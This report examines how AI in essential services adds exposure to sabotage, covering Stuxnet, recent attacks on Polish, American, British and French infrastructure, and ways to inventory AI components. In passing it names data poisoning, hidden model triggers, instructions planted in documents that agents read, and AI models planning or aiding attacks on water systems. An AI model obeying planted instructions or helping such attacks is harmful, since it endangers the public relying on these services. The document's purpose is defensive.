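# How the use of AI in markets, government and essential services creates openings for sabotage

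## What sabotage is and how AI changes what can be sabotaged

Sabotage is the deliberate damage, disruption or corruption of a service. Saboteurs have long attacked machinery, pipelines and records, and they began attacking software too once computers ran the machinery. Banks, public authorities and utilities now use artificial intelligence (AI) to forecast demand, detect fraud and plan maintenance, and in some places to help run equipment. These systems depend on data, a trained model and usually an outside supplier. Someone who can corrupt, misdirect or switch off any of these may be able to harm the service without going near the machinery.

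Sabotage became a separate offence in British law only in December 2023, when section 12 of the *National Security Act 2023* came into force. The Act's definition of damage includes destruction, alteration, contamination, interference, and any loss or reduction, even temporary, of access, availability, function, utility or reliability. The damaged asset can be an electronic system or information. For AI, the inclusion of reliability is especially important. A forecasting model whose accuracy falls from 99% to 90% still runs and may not set off an alarm, but anyone who deliberately caused the decline has done damage under this definition.

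In other respects the offence is narrow. The saboteur must intend the damage or be reckless about it, must act for a purpose prejudicial to the safety or interests of the United Kingdom, and must have a link to a foreign power. These conditions matter to a prosecutor, but a water company assessing its exposure can ignore the foreign link, because it loses the pump whether an angry contractor or an intelligence service wrecked it. The British government's factsheet on the offence, *Sabotage*, also describes a hypothetical case of sabotage by omission, in which a contractor at a nuclear company, on a foreign power's instructions, leaves out compulsory safety procedures and the site shuts down.

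Espionage is easy to mistake for sabotage because the break-ins can look identical. A spy generally wants the service to keep working so that it keeps supplying information. According to *Expanded liability under new national security acts* (Wood, 2023), the British offence of espionage covers obtaining or disclosing protected information, while sabotage covers damage to an asset. But one intrusion can serve both purposes. Hostile states may plant malware or a weakness now and use it years later, a practice British officials call pre-positioning.

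A fraudster, like a spy, needs the service to work. Tricking a bank's credit model into approving a bad loan is fraud, while corrupting the model until the bank has to stop lending is sabotage. Criminals who use ransomware lock an organisation's files and demand payment. Their motive is money, as in fraud, but they can stop a hospital's computers, as a saboteur would, and the British factsheet includes ransomware among the means of sabotage. Nobody intends an accident, but when a system fails, the people on shift may have no way of knowing for some time whether someone meant it to.

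### Offices, machines and models

An attack surface is all the points where a hostile party can try to enter or influence a system, such as a login page, a USB port, a supplier's maintenance link or an employee who opens attachments.

In most utilities, the attack surface has two parts. Office information technology (IT) stores and moves email, payroll and customer records. Operational technology (OT) consists of computers that monitor and control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and switches. Cary and Cebul (2020), in *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, describe how OT components fit together. Sensors take measurements, such as the pressure in a pipeline. A controller, which is a small industrial computer, applies rules programmed by engineers to the readings and sends commands to actuators, the motors and valves that change the physical process. Human operators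 watch the readings on a screen, where they can also change the settings. Attackers generally have to get into the office network first and then cross into the operational one, where they need engineering knowledge of the plant as well as hacking skills.

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from patterns in data, whereas a conventional program follows rules that someone wrote. A large language model (LLM) is a machine-learning model that takes in and produces ordinary language. Developers usually build some randomness into it, so the same question may get two different answers. An AI agent can also carry out tasks, using software tools and access rights. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the American cybersecurity agency CISA with partner agencies in the United States and six other countries,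 describes roughly where these systems are used. Predictive models are typically used close to the equipment, to detect early signs of a fault or estimate when a machine will need maintenance. LLMs are typically used on the business side, sometimes with data that staff have exported from the plant.

None of this is entirely new. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji et al., 2024) traces the use of AI to scan security logs for anomalies back to the 1990s.

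An organisation's software supply chain is all the code, updates and online services that it runs but other people make. With AI, the chain also includes trained models and the data used to train them.

### Attacks with AI, attacks on AI, and AI that fails by itself

Discussion of AI and critical infrastructure often runs three different problems together.

Some attackers use AI as a tool. It can help them map a complicated network, find a way in, or make an intrusion harder to notice. A utility faces this problem even if it has never bought an AI product. Participants in the workshop behind the report by Crichton and colleagues worried about it a good deal. But the report notes that capable attackers were already targeting infrastructure and that AI alone does not necessarily make the threat new.

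Other attackers target an organisation's own AI, using openings that did not exist before the organisation adopted it. They may plant false material in a model's training data, hide a trigger inside the model, or place instructions in a document that an agent will read and follow.

AI can also cause harm without a human attacker, and CISA and its partners describe several ways this happens. A model can drift, losing accuracy because the plant has changed since the model was trained. An LLM can hallucinate, producing a plausible but false answer. A monitoring system can raise so many false alarms that operators stop production unnecessarily or lose track of what matters. The agencies think LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

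Official bodies use slightly different categories. The US Department of Homeland Security, as Government Technology reported, named AI-driven attacks, attacks on AI systems, and design flaws. These are close to the division above, but "design flaws" is too narrow a label for the last group, because a well-designed model can still become less accurate once someone replaces the pumps it learned from. The draft Cyber AI Profile from NIST, the American standards institute, also has three parts, but its third is the use of AI for defence, and it has no separate part for accidental failure.

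The main subject here is attacks on an organisation's own AI, because adoption creates this part of the problem and the adopter can do most about it. Cheaper and better tools for attackers also matter, because they let more people try the new openings. A criminal group may be able to exploit a weakness that only a state could have exploited before. Accidental failures matter because they give attackers cover. Operators who have seen a model drift twice this year will probably blame drift for the third odd result. Cary and Cebul describe a deliberate version of this, in which an attacker sets off false alarms until staff stop responding.

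### Stuxnet and SolarWinds

Two well-known operations from before the current wave of AI adoption show what saboteurs and spies could already do.

Stuxnet was malicious software, discovered in 2010, that attacked the controllers at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011) says that its makers aimed to make the controllers work as the attacker wished and to hide the change from the operators. The security company Symantec later analysed an early version that interfered with valves. This version recorded the plant's readings during normal running and played them back during an attack, so that the operators' screens showed nothing wrong. It also blocked operators who tried to change the valve settings during the attack.

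It is unclear whether this early version ever broke anything. Its makers later switched to altering the speed of the centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich the uranium. The evidence of damage is circumstantial. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) concludes from international inspectors' reports that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than a tenth of the largest number installed there up to that time. Up to ten percent of these machines broke each year anyway, but this loss was larger than expected and happened quickly. Speeds written into the malware also matched those of the Iranian machines. However, Albright, Brannan and Walrond could not confirm that the plant used the particular components Stuxnet looked for, and they called Stuxnet a reasonable explanation with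 questions still open. Iran's president admitted only that hostile software had caused trouble in "a limited number" of centrifuges.

Operators in a control room infer the state of a machine from figures on a screen, so an attacker who controls the figures can mislead them. The operators can still walk over to the machine and hear that something is wrong. A model that works only from the data feed has no second source unless someone builds one in. This is presumably why CISA and its partners want operators to practise checking AI output against separate instruments and their own senses.

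SolarWinds is a Texan company whose Orion software lets large organisations monitor their computer networks. US federal agencies and many of the largest American firms used it. In December 2020, the company acknowledged that hackers had put malware into the service that delivered Orion's updates (Krebs on Security, 2020). It said in a regulatory filing that it had written to about 33,000 customers and believed that fewer than 18,000 had installed the tainted version (Paganini, 2020).

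The figure of 18,000 still cited for the SolarWinds attack refers to customers who installed the compromised update, not to those the intruders went on to hack. The Record's *SolarWinds says fewer than 100 customers were impacted by supply chain attack* covers a later filing in which the company estimated that second group at fewer than 100. iTnews' *SolarWinds says "fewer than 18,000" customers compromised* describes suspected Russian hackers who watched businesses and governments unnoticed for almost nine months. This was espionage rather than sabotage, but saboteurs could use the same route. The customers had installed their vendor's updates, as security staff everywhere advise, and intruders who can run their own code inside a network can often delete or alter files as well as copy them. An organisation that lets a supplier change its software is therefore also trusting anyone who has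 broken into that supplier.

### Added exposure

Neither operation depended on the victim using AI, so forged readings and poisoned updates were already risks without it. Only part of the sabotage risk to a service that uses AI is therefore due to the AI. That part is the added exposure, which is the service's sabotage risk with AI minus its risk without AI.

Suppose a pump fills a town's water tank, and its controller follows a fixed rule that starts the pump when the water level falls below two metres and stops it when the level reaches four. A saboteur can tamper with the level sensor, the controller, the operator's screen, the laptop on which the engineer edits the rule, or the pump itself. This attack surface is small, and an engineer can check the rule by reading it.

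Now the water company replaces the rule with a model that predicts demand and pumps when electricity is cheap. The sensor, controller, screen and pump all remain. The model also needs a feed of past consumption, weather forecasts and power prices, and false figures in that feed can empty the tank as surely as a false level reading. The vendor wants a connection to the site to monitor the model's performance, and someone who steals the vendor's credentials may get in the same way. Every few months an update brings a new version of the model, which nobody at the water company can check by reading it. After some years the staff may also no longer be able to run the pump by hand, an effect that CISA and its partners call skill erosion.

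The comparison has to start from an accurate account of the system before AI was added. If the old controller already had a remote maintenance link to its manufacturer, that link does not count as a new opening, though a second one would. The comparison must also include the openings that AI removes. A model that monitors vibration and temperature can detect a worn bearing weeks before it fails, whether the wear is ordinary or deliberate. Such monitoring might give early warning of sabotage like Stuxnet, which did slow damage that was easy to confuse with ordinary breakage.

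In its simplest form, risk is the yearly probability of an event multiplied by the size of the loss. Write *p*₀ and *c*₀ for the probability and the loss without AI, and *p*₁ and *c*₁ for the same quantities with it:

added exposure = (*p*₁ × *c*₁) − (*p*₀ × *c*₀)

In an invented example, the yearly chance of successful sabotage under the fixed rule is 1 percent, and sabotage stops the pump for ten days. The expected loss is 0.1 days a year. The model's extra openings raise the chance to 3 percent, but its early warnings cut the stoppage to two days. The expected loss falls to 0.06 days, so added exposure is negative and the company is safer with the AI. If instead the staff have forgotten how to run the pump by hand and the stoppage lasts twenty days, the expected loss is 0.6 days, six times the loss under the fixed rule. No water company knows its probabilities this well. The exercise is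 useful mainly because it makes people consider how long a stoppage would last, which they can do something about, as well as the chance of a break-in.

The benefit also depends on where the monitoring model gets its data. If it relies on the same sensor readings that an attacker has learned to forge, it will report a healthy pump. Cary and Cebul warn that attackers could also use machine learning to produce false data that such detectors accept as normal. A separate vibration sensor, wired independently of the controller, would be much harder to fool at the same time. A hacker cannot reach a mechanical relief valve that has no network connection.

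Two companies can therefore buy the same model and differ greatly in how much exposure it adds. CISA and its partners prefer that the plant send data out to the model and that the model have no standing access to the plant. If a pump model is set up this way and can only recommend a schedule to an engineer, a saboteur still has to persuade the engineer to follow a harmful one. If the vendor can reach the model from outside and the model can start the motor itself, a saboteur who takes control of the model can run the pump without an engineer's approval.

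## Who sabotages essential services now, and by what route

To judge how much AI adds to a service's exposure to sabotage, we need to know how much sabotage the service already faces and how it happens. Four cases between December 2025 and October 2026 give a reasonable baseline. Attackers stopped or damaged equipment at Polish energy sites, American waterworks, a British power plant and French supermarkets. Polish investigators have published two long technical reports on their case, but most public information about the British case comes from a single newspaper.

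### Polish energy sites, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during snow and low temperatures, attackers struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a combined heat and power plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency team, compared the attacks to arson because their only aim was destruction. Its *Energy Sector Incident Report* describes how the attackers got into the farms. Each farm had an internet-facing remote access device that did not require a second login step. Companies in the industry often reuse passwords across sites, so one stolen password may have given access to several farms. Equipment behind the device still had its default passwords. The attackers wrecked controllers, and the grid operators lost contact with the farms, which kept generating electricity. Losing all 30 at once would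 not have destabilised the Polish grid.

The large heat plant had shown signs of intruders since March. On the day of the attack, the intruders tried to spread a wiper, malware that destroys data, but the plant's security software blocked it.

A smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, fared worse. Its steam turbine and water treatment stopped, but the operators reloaded their backups before any customer lost heat. Contractors were doing maintenance there at the time, and the company assumed one of their engineers had made a mistake. CERT Polska knew about the other attacks and suspected otherwise, but needed more than three months to work out what had happened. Its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes how the attackers went from a hacked wind farm into a private mobile network that a grid operator uses to communicate with remote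 equipment, and from there to a controller at the heat plant that still had its default password. CERT Polska knows of no earlier attack by this route.

The attackers' servers and hacked routers largely matched those of Static Tundra, a group that The Hacker News (2026) describes as linked to Russia's Federal Security Service. The security companies ESET and Dragos blamed, with moderate confidence, a different group, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian-Linked Hackers Accessed Polish Power Plant OT Network Through Private APN* identifies as Sandworm. Sandworm also works for the Russian state. CERT Polska found some similarities to Sandworm's tools, but too few to determine whether Sandworm took part.

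The attackers probably used a large language model to write the script that destroyed files at the manufacturing company, but the route CERT Polska reconstructed did not pass through any AI belonging to the victims. They seem to have chosen the script's method of overwriting files for speed, but it was slower than overwriting each file completely. The script had no distinctive features, so CERT Polska could not use it to help identify the attackers.

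### American water systems, 2026

American agencies warned about attacks on water controllers months before the worst of them. In the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), first issued in April, seven agencies blamed a group affiliated with Iran for disrupting controllers in water, energy and local government since at least March. The group looked for controllers it could reach directly from the internet. It changed the figures on operators' screens, as Stuxnet's makers had done, and disabled alarms and emergency shutdowns. At one site, the hackers left the controller's ordinary functions in place and overrode only the instructions that kept the process within safe limits. The agencies attribute an earlier campaign, which began in November 2023 and compromised at least 75 devices, to hackers affiliated with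 Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

A larger wave of attacks began on 26 July 2026. Hackers disrupted more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota, and Municipal Sewer & Water (2026) reported attacks on nine more in Michigan. Within days, utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents. The intruders again reached controllers over the internet, then changed the passwords to lock out the operators. According to The Record, CISA said this led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. State officials said drinking water quality had not suffered.

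The case against Iran is weaker for the July wave than for the spring attacks. Some intelligence officials told reporters they suspected Iran, but the federal government had not confirmed its involvement by early August, according to the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026). Wired reported that an industry memo tied the July attacks to Iran, but Nextgov/FCW's *CISA urges water utilities to take exposed systems down after Minnesota hacks* (2026) found no direct evidence of a link in the memo. None of the official accounts says that a utility's own AI played a role.

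### A British power plant, July 2026

In August 2026, The Telegraph reported that hackers linked to Iran had shut down a small British power plant for four days in July. Officials declined to identify the plant, according to Ynet's *Iranian hackers shut UK power plant for four days in unprecedented cyberattack*, which relays the Telegraph report. In a statement carried by World Israel News' *Iranian hackers shut down UK power plant for days* (2026), the British energy department confirmed an incident at a small generator but did not say who was responsible. It said the wider energy system was never at risk.

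The hackers' route into the British plant is unknown. When *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (Sabin, 2026) covered the case, the type of plant and the devices the hackers had reached were still secret, so nobody outside the investigation can say whether AI at the plant played a part. Markus Mueller of Nozomi Networks, a security company, had medium confidence that the same attackers hit the British plant and the American waterworks. If he is right, an exposed controller is the most likely route, but this is a guess.

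A government source told The Telegraph that the site was far too small to be legally required to report cyberattacks. Other small generators may have had similar incidents that never became public, so a baseline built from published cases is probably too low.

### French supermarkets, October 2026

On the night of 11 to 12 October 2026, hackers took control of refrigeration systems in French supermarkets and triggered their defrosting cycles. Temperatures reached 50°C for about six hours and shops threw away fresh and frozen food, according to the Los Angeles Times' *French cybersecurity authority warns attack may be ongoing* (2026). The economy minister said about 700 sites were affected. Intermarché, one of the chains, cited losses of tens of millions of euros in a day, and Paris prosecutors are investigating fires as well as spoiled food.

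Gândul's *Incident de securitate ce vizează vulnerabilități ale unor instalații frigorifice* reported that the official French alert concerned refrigeration controllers that anyone could reach directly from the internet. Danfoss, a Danish company that made some of them, told the news agency AFP that most of the affected equipment was old and no longer received security updates, according to Khaleej Times' *French supermarkets suffer refrigerator shutdown after 'unprecedented' cyberattack* (2026). Gulf News' *Hackers raise supermarket fridge temperatures to 50°C in massive cyberattack* reported that researchers had already found flaws in some Danfoss controllers, but that investigators had not confirmed which weakness the attackers used.

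Nobody has claimed responsibility for the attack, and officials have named no suspect. François Deruty, a former operations director at the French cybersecurity agency, told reporters that the culprit could be anyone from a state to a disgruntled student. Kevin Tellier, an engineer at the security company Synacktiv, thought a 15-year-old could have done it, as Yeni Şafak's *French supermarkets hit by cyberattack on refrigeration systems* reported. Tom's Guide's *AI researcher warns cyberattacks could take down power, banking and water* found no confirmed evidence that AI was involved. The hackers manipulated ordinary refrigeration controllers, and the published accounts do not mention the shops using AI.

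### Do older weaknesses matter more than AI?

A sceptic could conclude from these cases that AI is a distraction. The Polish farms let people log in from the internet with only a password. The American utilities had put controllers online, and many of the French shops ran equipment that its maker had stopped updating. After the Minnesota attacks, CISA recommended disconnecting controllers from the internet, changing default passwords, and accepting remote connections only from known computers. Security Affairs' *CISA Urges Utilities to Remove Internet-Exposed PLCs After Minnesota Attacks* reprints this list, and none of it concerns AI. Many utilities are short of staff and money, and an engineer who spends a month assessing a forecasting model has less time to look for exposed controllers.

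The sceptic is right about what most of these organisations should fix first. But the absence of attacks through AI is weak evidence that AI is safe, because attackers can only use what their victims have installed, and a small waterworks may have had no AI to attack. Past incidents would also have made the private mobile network in Poland look safe. CERT Polska found that the network's faulty configuration was common among Polish organisations, yet it knew of no attack that had used such a network before the one that stopped the turbine in December 2025.

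Some attacks may also be missing from the record because nobody recognised them. The company that ran the smaller Polish plant blamed a contractor when its turbine stopped. An attack that made a demand forecast wrong by a few percent would be even easier to mistake for an ordinary error.

This reply explains why there would be few known attacks through AI even if AI were vulnerable, but it does not show that such attacks are coming. A saboteur who can log in with a default password has little reason to spend months corrupting a model.

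As an organisation fixes its other weaknesses, AI accounts for a larger share of the remaining sabotage risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that internet-exposed controllers give a utility a 5 percent yearly chance of sabotage and its AI adds 1 percentage point, a sixth of the total. If the utility takes the controllers off the internet and cuts the risk from them to 0.5 percent, AI accounts for two-thirds of what is left, although the risk from AI has not changed.

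Adopting AI can also add more of the older weaknesses, such as a weak password on the vendor's connection to a model. Tellier, quoted by Yeni Şafak, similarly said that central management platforms for refrigeration save retailers money but also create single points of failure.

### What AI gives attackers

So far, public evidence of AI in sabotage concerns attackers' tools much more than victims' systems. Mueller told Sabin that attackers might once have needed to get a specialised controller, or study its manuals, before attacking it. AI reduces that work. In the NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), published in August, five American agencies warned that unnamed attackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens controllers. The agencies thought the attackers were mostly exploring and preparing for later disruption. The attackers again got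 in through known flaws and weak passwords.

This does not mean that AI was behind the July water attacks. The official notice about those attacks covered controllers from a different manufacturer, Rockwell Automation, according to ES&E Magazine's *FBI, EPA warn of cyberattacks targeting PLCs at multiple U.S. water utilities*.

*AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Frenos, a security company, tested how well ten AI models can plan attacks on industrial systems such as water treatment. Three models succeeded in roughly 90 percent of attempts, while three that the researchers considered frontier models succeeded in only 17.9 to 31.9 percent. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the best foreign one succeeded 36.2 percent of the time and the best American one 5.2 percent. The strongest results came from commercial models, whose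 owners can block a customer, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

The success rates come from 2,520 attempts to write a complete plan. The study ran nearly 17,000 tests in total, and most of the others covered individual decisions, while 576 were simulated runs. Frenos gave the models information about their targets, and the study involved no real plant. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* adds that the models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they lacked, so it is hard to know how many of the "successful" plans would have worked. Frenos accepted that it had not shown AI finding targets or carrying out attacks without human direction. But it used a fairly simple set-up, and its chief technology officer, Harry Thomas, thought a better one could have improved the results. As a security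 vendor, Frenos has a commercial interest in the subject. It also withheld the models' names, so outsiders cannot repeat the test.

In at least one reported attempt, in January 2026, attackers used Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, against a water utility in Mexico. According to Yeni Şafak, they used it to identify monitoring interfaces but failed to breach the operational controls.

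### States, criminals, activists and insiders

Saboteurs differ in what they want, how long they will wait and how much access they start with, and whether an AI component is worth targeting depends largely on these differences.

States use sabotage to weaken or threaten other countries. Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in April 2026 that his agency was handling about four nationally significant incidents a week, most of which came directly or indirectly from states. A state can pay people to study a target for months, as someone probably did at the large Polish heat plant. But state-backed hackers can also be opportunists. The group that attacked American controllers seems to have targeted whichever ones it found online. Corrupting a model appeals to a patient state because it can delay the damage until it is useful, and the damage may then look like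 an accident.

Criminals want money and prefer to get it soon. They earn nothing by making a model slightly less accurate, because a victim will not pay to fix a problem it has not noticed. They would gain more by locking a hospital or bank out of an AI service it can no longer work without. Most activists want attention, and they usually have no inside access and little patience. Ruining a shop's food would attract more publicity than causing a bad forecast, although making a public chatbot give absurd answers might also work.

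Insiders are employees or contractors who may act out of resentment, for money or on someone else's orders. They already have working accounts and know what normal operation looks like, advantages that an outsider may need months to gain. An insider who prepares training data or sets a model's alarm thresholds can do damage in the course of ordinary work. Investigators have not publicly blamed an insider in any of the four cases.

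States and insiders probably have the most to gain from attacking AI components, especially when a state recruits an insider. This judgement is based on their motives and access, because none of the four cases tests it. State-backed attackers can also do damage unnoticed without touching AI, as the FBI and its partners found when hackers disabled alarms on ordinary controllers. They would have more reason to attack the AI if defenders had secured those controllers.

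States may not keep their advantage in patience. Thomas pointed out to Sabin that AI does not need to eat or sleep. A criminal or activist with a capable AI agent might be able to explore a network slowly over a long period, which once required a paid team.

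## Listing where AI is used and what it is allowed to do

An organisation has to know what AI it runs before it can judge how much exposure that AI adds. Official guidance only partly covers this. CISA's *Foundations for OT Cybersecurity* (2025) explains how to list operational technology: decide what the list covers, inspect the site and survey the network, record the details of each device, group the devices by importance or function, and keep the list current. It names 14 details to collect first, such as the manufacturer, network address and user accounts, but they don't include whether the device contains AI or what that AI may do. In December 2025, CISA and its partners told operators to list their AI components and anything that relies on them, but did not specify what to record about each one.

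An AI inventory can fill this gap in four steps:

1. Name the service. Start from what the public receives, such as safe water in the eastern half of town, and not from a list of software licences.
2. Find every AI component that the service depends on. This means walking round the site, surveying the network, reading contracts and vendors' release notes, and asking the people on shift what they use.
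3. Record each component's data sources, supplier, connections and authority level, which is what the component may do. Trace the data to where they originate. "The data platform" is not a source, but the flow meter at the reservoir is.
4. Ask what happens to the service if the component's output is wrong, late or absent.

The answers to the last step can differ a great deal. For example, a model might suggest how much chlorine to add to drinking water. If its output is missing, the operator sees a blank screen and works out the dose by hand. If the output is late, the operator may use an old figure without realising it. The operator will probably notice a wildly wrong figure, but may miss a dose that is a fifth too low until someone tests the water. An organisation that has planned only for outages is prepared only for missing output, which is the easiest of these failures to notice.

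### Four authority levels

Some AI systems only inform. A model that monitors a pump and reports a worn bearing leaves the engineers to decide what to do. Other systems also recommend an action, such as a chlorine dose, which an operator then enters. A third kind carries out the action itself once a person approves it. A benefits office might use one to prepare a batch of payments and send them when an official clicks a button. A fourth kind acts alone within limits. A bank's fraud model might block any suspicious card payment under £500 and leave larger ones to staff.

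The inventory should record what the system's access rights permit, even if the manual describes a narrower role. If the benefits software has an account that can send money without an official's approval, a saboteur who controls the software can also send money without that approval.

### When a recommendation works like a command

An attacker could use an AI system that only makes recommendations to choose the action a person takes, even though the system looks safe because it cannot act itself. *SoK*, a review of research on AI in critical infrastructure (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), describes how this could happen at an electricity grid operator. An attacker corrupts one of the sources that an AI assistant consults, and the assistant then recommends a switching action that is unsafe but plausible. The person on duty still has formal control, but is short of time and tired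 of alarms, and accepts the advice because it seems to follow procedure.

This case is hypothetical, but experiments show that people do sometimes follow bad advice from machines. Psychologists call over-reliance on automated advice "automation bias". In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their performance overall, but in about 7 percent of cases, wrong advice made an expert abandon a correct judgement. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it did make the experts rely more on the AI, and their errors grew larger. More experienced experts relied on it less.

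The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. An operator who can accept a dose suggested by AI with one click, but must fill in a form to reject it, is similarly tempted to accept a wrong dose.

There is also evidence that experiments exaggerate automation bias. Among the studies reviewed in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine found the bias and four did not. Five of the nine used online gig workers, who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. When experts did tasks from their own jobs, the bias was much weaker or absent. Control-room operators are also experts doing their own jobs, so they are probably better than the gig workers at catching bad advice.

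They may still not be good enough, because these experiments did not involve an attacker. A saboteur can choose a plausible error, time it for a busy night, and try again, whereas an ordinary model's errors vary in size and happen at any hour. An operator who catches 90 percent of bad recommendations has only a 35 percent chance of catching ten in a row. That figure is too pessimistic because it treats each catch as independent, and an operator who had caught three bad recommendations would presumably start checking everything. But the operator might also blame model drift and report the problem to the vendor rather than to the security team.

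The inventory should include how people use the AI's advice in practice. A high acceptance rate may only mean that the advice is good. It is more worrying if operators accept advice within seconds or have no separate reading to check it against. If staff on a night shift accept nearly every recommendation without checking, the organisation should assess the system as though it acted alone.

### The Purdue model

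A component's position in the network affects who can reach it and what it can reach. Engineers often describe this position with the Purdue model, which divides an industrial organisation's computers into layers, from the devices directly connected to the physical process up to the business network. The December 2025 guidance gives examples of AI at each layer.

| Level | What it contains | Examples of AI use |
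|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Supplies the data for training models and spotting deviations |
| 1: local controllers | Small industrial computers that run a process | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or keep the process in a safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Operators' screens and control systems for one process | Predictive models that spot early signs of faults |
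| 3: site-wide supervision | Systems for the whole site, including databases of past readings | Predictive maintenance and recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Corporate IT | LLMs and AI agents that improve workflows, and analysis of combined plant and office data |

Predictive models usually run near the equipment and language models in the office, so the split between them falls between levels 3 and 4. But CISA and its partners describe this split only as typical, so an inventory should also look for language models in the control room. Some industrial devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work, which would give a device at one of the lowest levels a link to the outside.

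A component's level also doesn't show how much authority it has. A model inside a controller at level 1 might only raise a flag, while a scheduling model on the business network can have much more power if its schedule goes to the controllers without anyone checking it. The inventory should record both where a model runs and where its output goes.

### What inventories miss

Staff do not always tell their employer which AI tools they use. Shadow AI is AI that people use at work without approval, security review or records. Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026), in *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, interviewed 32 senior staff at 27 Australian organisations, ten in water, ten in energy and seven in communications. People at 26 of the 27 reported shadow AI, and the exception had blocked unapproved tools early. One participant thought "close to 80 or 90%" of people used it. Staff mostly used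 public chatbots to draft documents, look things up and help with code, and some had uploaded engineering drawings.

The paper's evidence that shadow AI is common comes from senior people describing their own organisations. The researchers did not measure use from network logs, although some participants drew on theirs, and one said that monitoring software had raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month. The paper relies mainly on argument to claim that this use weakens security. Participants reported no major incident, and several called the breaches minor. The paper's threat model also assumes well-meaning employees, so linking shadow AI to sabotage takes further reasoning. The drawings are one plausible link, because CISA and its partners regard network diagrams and schematics as highly valuable to attackers, and a drawing in someone's chatbot account is outside the utility's protection.

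The participants also said that they had seen no shadow AI agents, but senior managers may be the last to find out about them. At one organisation, staff had built their own AI tools to search internal documents, and managers found out only when the staff wanted to share them.

Commercial surveys suggest that some unapproved AI tools have access to other systems. Rowe's *Risks of 'Shadow AI'* reports a survey of 2,000 people in Britain and the United States for the security company BlackFog, in which about half admitted connecting AI tools to other work systems without approval. Most respondents presumably do not work in utilities, and BlackFog has a commercial interest in the subject. Another survey, by the technology company TrustedTech, found that 65 percent of decision-makers used shadow AI, against 31 percent of other employees, according to Help Net Security's *Turns out the C-suite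 loves shadow AI* (2026). An inventory should therefore include the AI used by the people who commissioned it. Managers may also overestimate how much they know about AI use. TechTarget's *Employees' shadow AI use is poorly monitored, survey finds* describes a survey by Bitdefender, another security vendor, in which 58 percent of IT and security managers claimed full knowledge of the AI in use, but only 46 percent of practitioners did.

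An organisation that bans AI still needs an inventory, because some employees may keep using it. Nearly a third of the employees in the TrustedTech survey said they would do so despite a ban and the threat of discipline, and some of the Australian participants feared that a ban would push people to use AI on their own phones, where the company could not see it. An organisation will probably get a more complete list if it promises not to punish people for their answers.

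AI also enters organisations without any employee choosing it, when vendors add AI features to products approved years ago. Participants in the Australian study complained that suppliers switched on features unprompted, mentioned them only in small print, or changed the underlying model without notice. An inventory may therefore be out of date within two months, even if nobody has bought anything. CISA and its partners advise operators to negotiate contracts that require vendors to disclose AI features, say where the models run and let the operator turn features off. Someone also has to check each update against the inventory, which is tedious for a small utility with hundreds of products.

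AI used by contractors is even harder to find. If an engineering firm uses a language model to write code for a pump controller and delivers only the code, the utility will have a record of the code but not of the model. The joint guidance recommends that operators agree on responsibilities with system integrators and managed service providers, the firms that assemble and run systems for them. The Australian study focused on operators' own organisations, so it gives little idea of how much AI their contractors use. A utility can at least ask about AI use in the contract, and again when the firm changes its tools.

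### Five questions for comparing services

A finished inventory may contain dozens of entries, so the organisation needs a way to decide which to examine first. It can ask how much authority each AI system has, how fast the system's errors take effect, how many organisations share its supplier, whether the service can run without it, and how long recovery takes.

Most of the details in such a list concern the size of the loss. An error that takes effect slowly leaves time to catch it, and a service that can run without its AI will be down for less time. The AI's authority also affects the chance that sabotage succeeds. A supplier shared by many customers is a more attractive target, and many of those customers may fail together.

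Tarn Valley Water is a fictional utility that supplies 80,000 people and has three AI systems. A pump scheduler forecasts demand and runs the pumps by itself, within limits on the tank level. A chlorine adviser, which a consultant built for the utility alone, calculates a recommended dose every 15 minutes. A work-order assistant, based on a language model, drafts repair orders and sends them to crews once a supervisor approves them. Nobody at the utility chose the assistant, which came with an update to the maintenance software.

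| Question | Pump scheduler | Chlorine adviser | Work-order assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much authority does the AI have? | Acts alone within limits | Recommends, but operators accept 98% of doses, usually within seconds | Acts after approval |
| How fast do its errors take effect? | About eight hours, when the tank runs low | Less than an hour | Days or weeks |
| How many organisations share its supplier? | About 40 | None | Thousands |
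| Can the service run without it? | Yes, on the old fixed rule, which staff tested in March | Yes, but only two of the eleven operators have recently set a dose by hand | Yes, with paper orders |
| How long does recovery take? | An hour | Three days, to flush the pipes and test the water | A week, to recheck the repair list |

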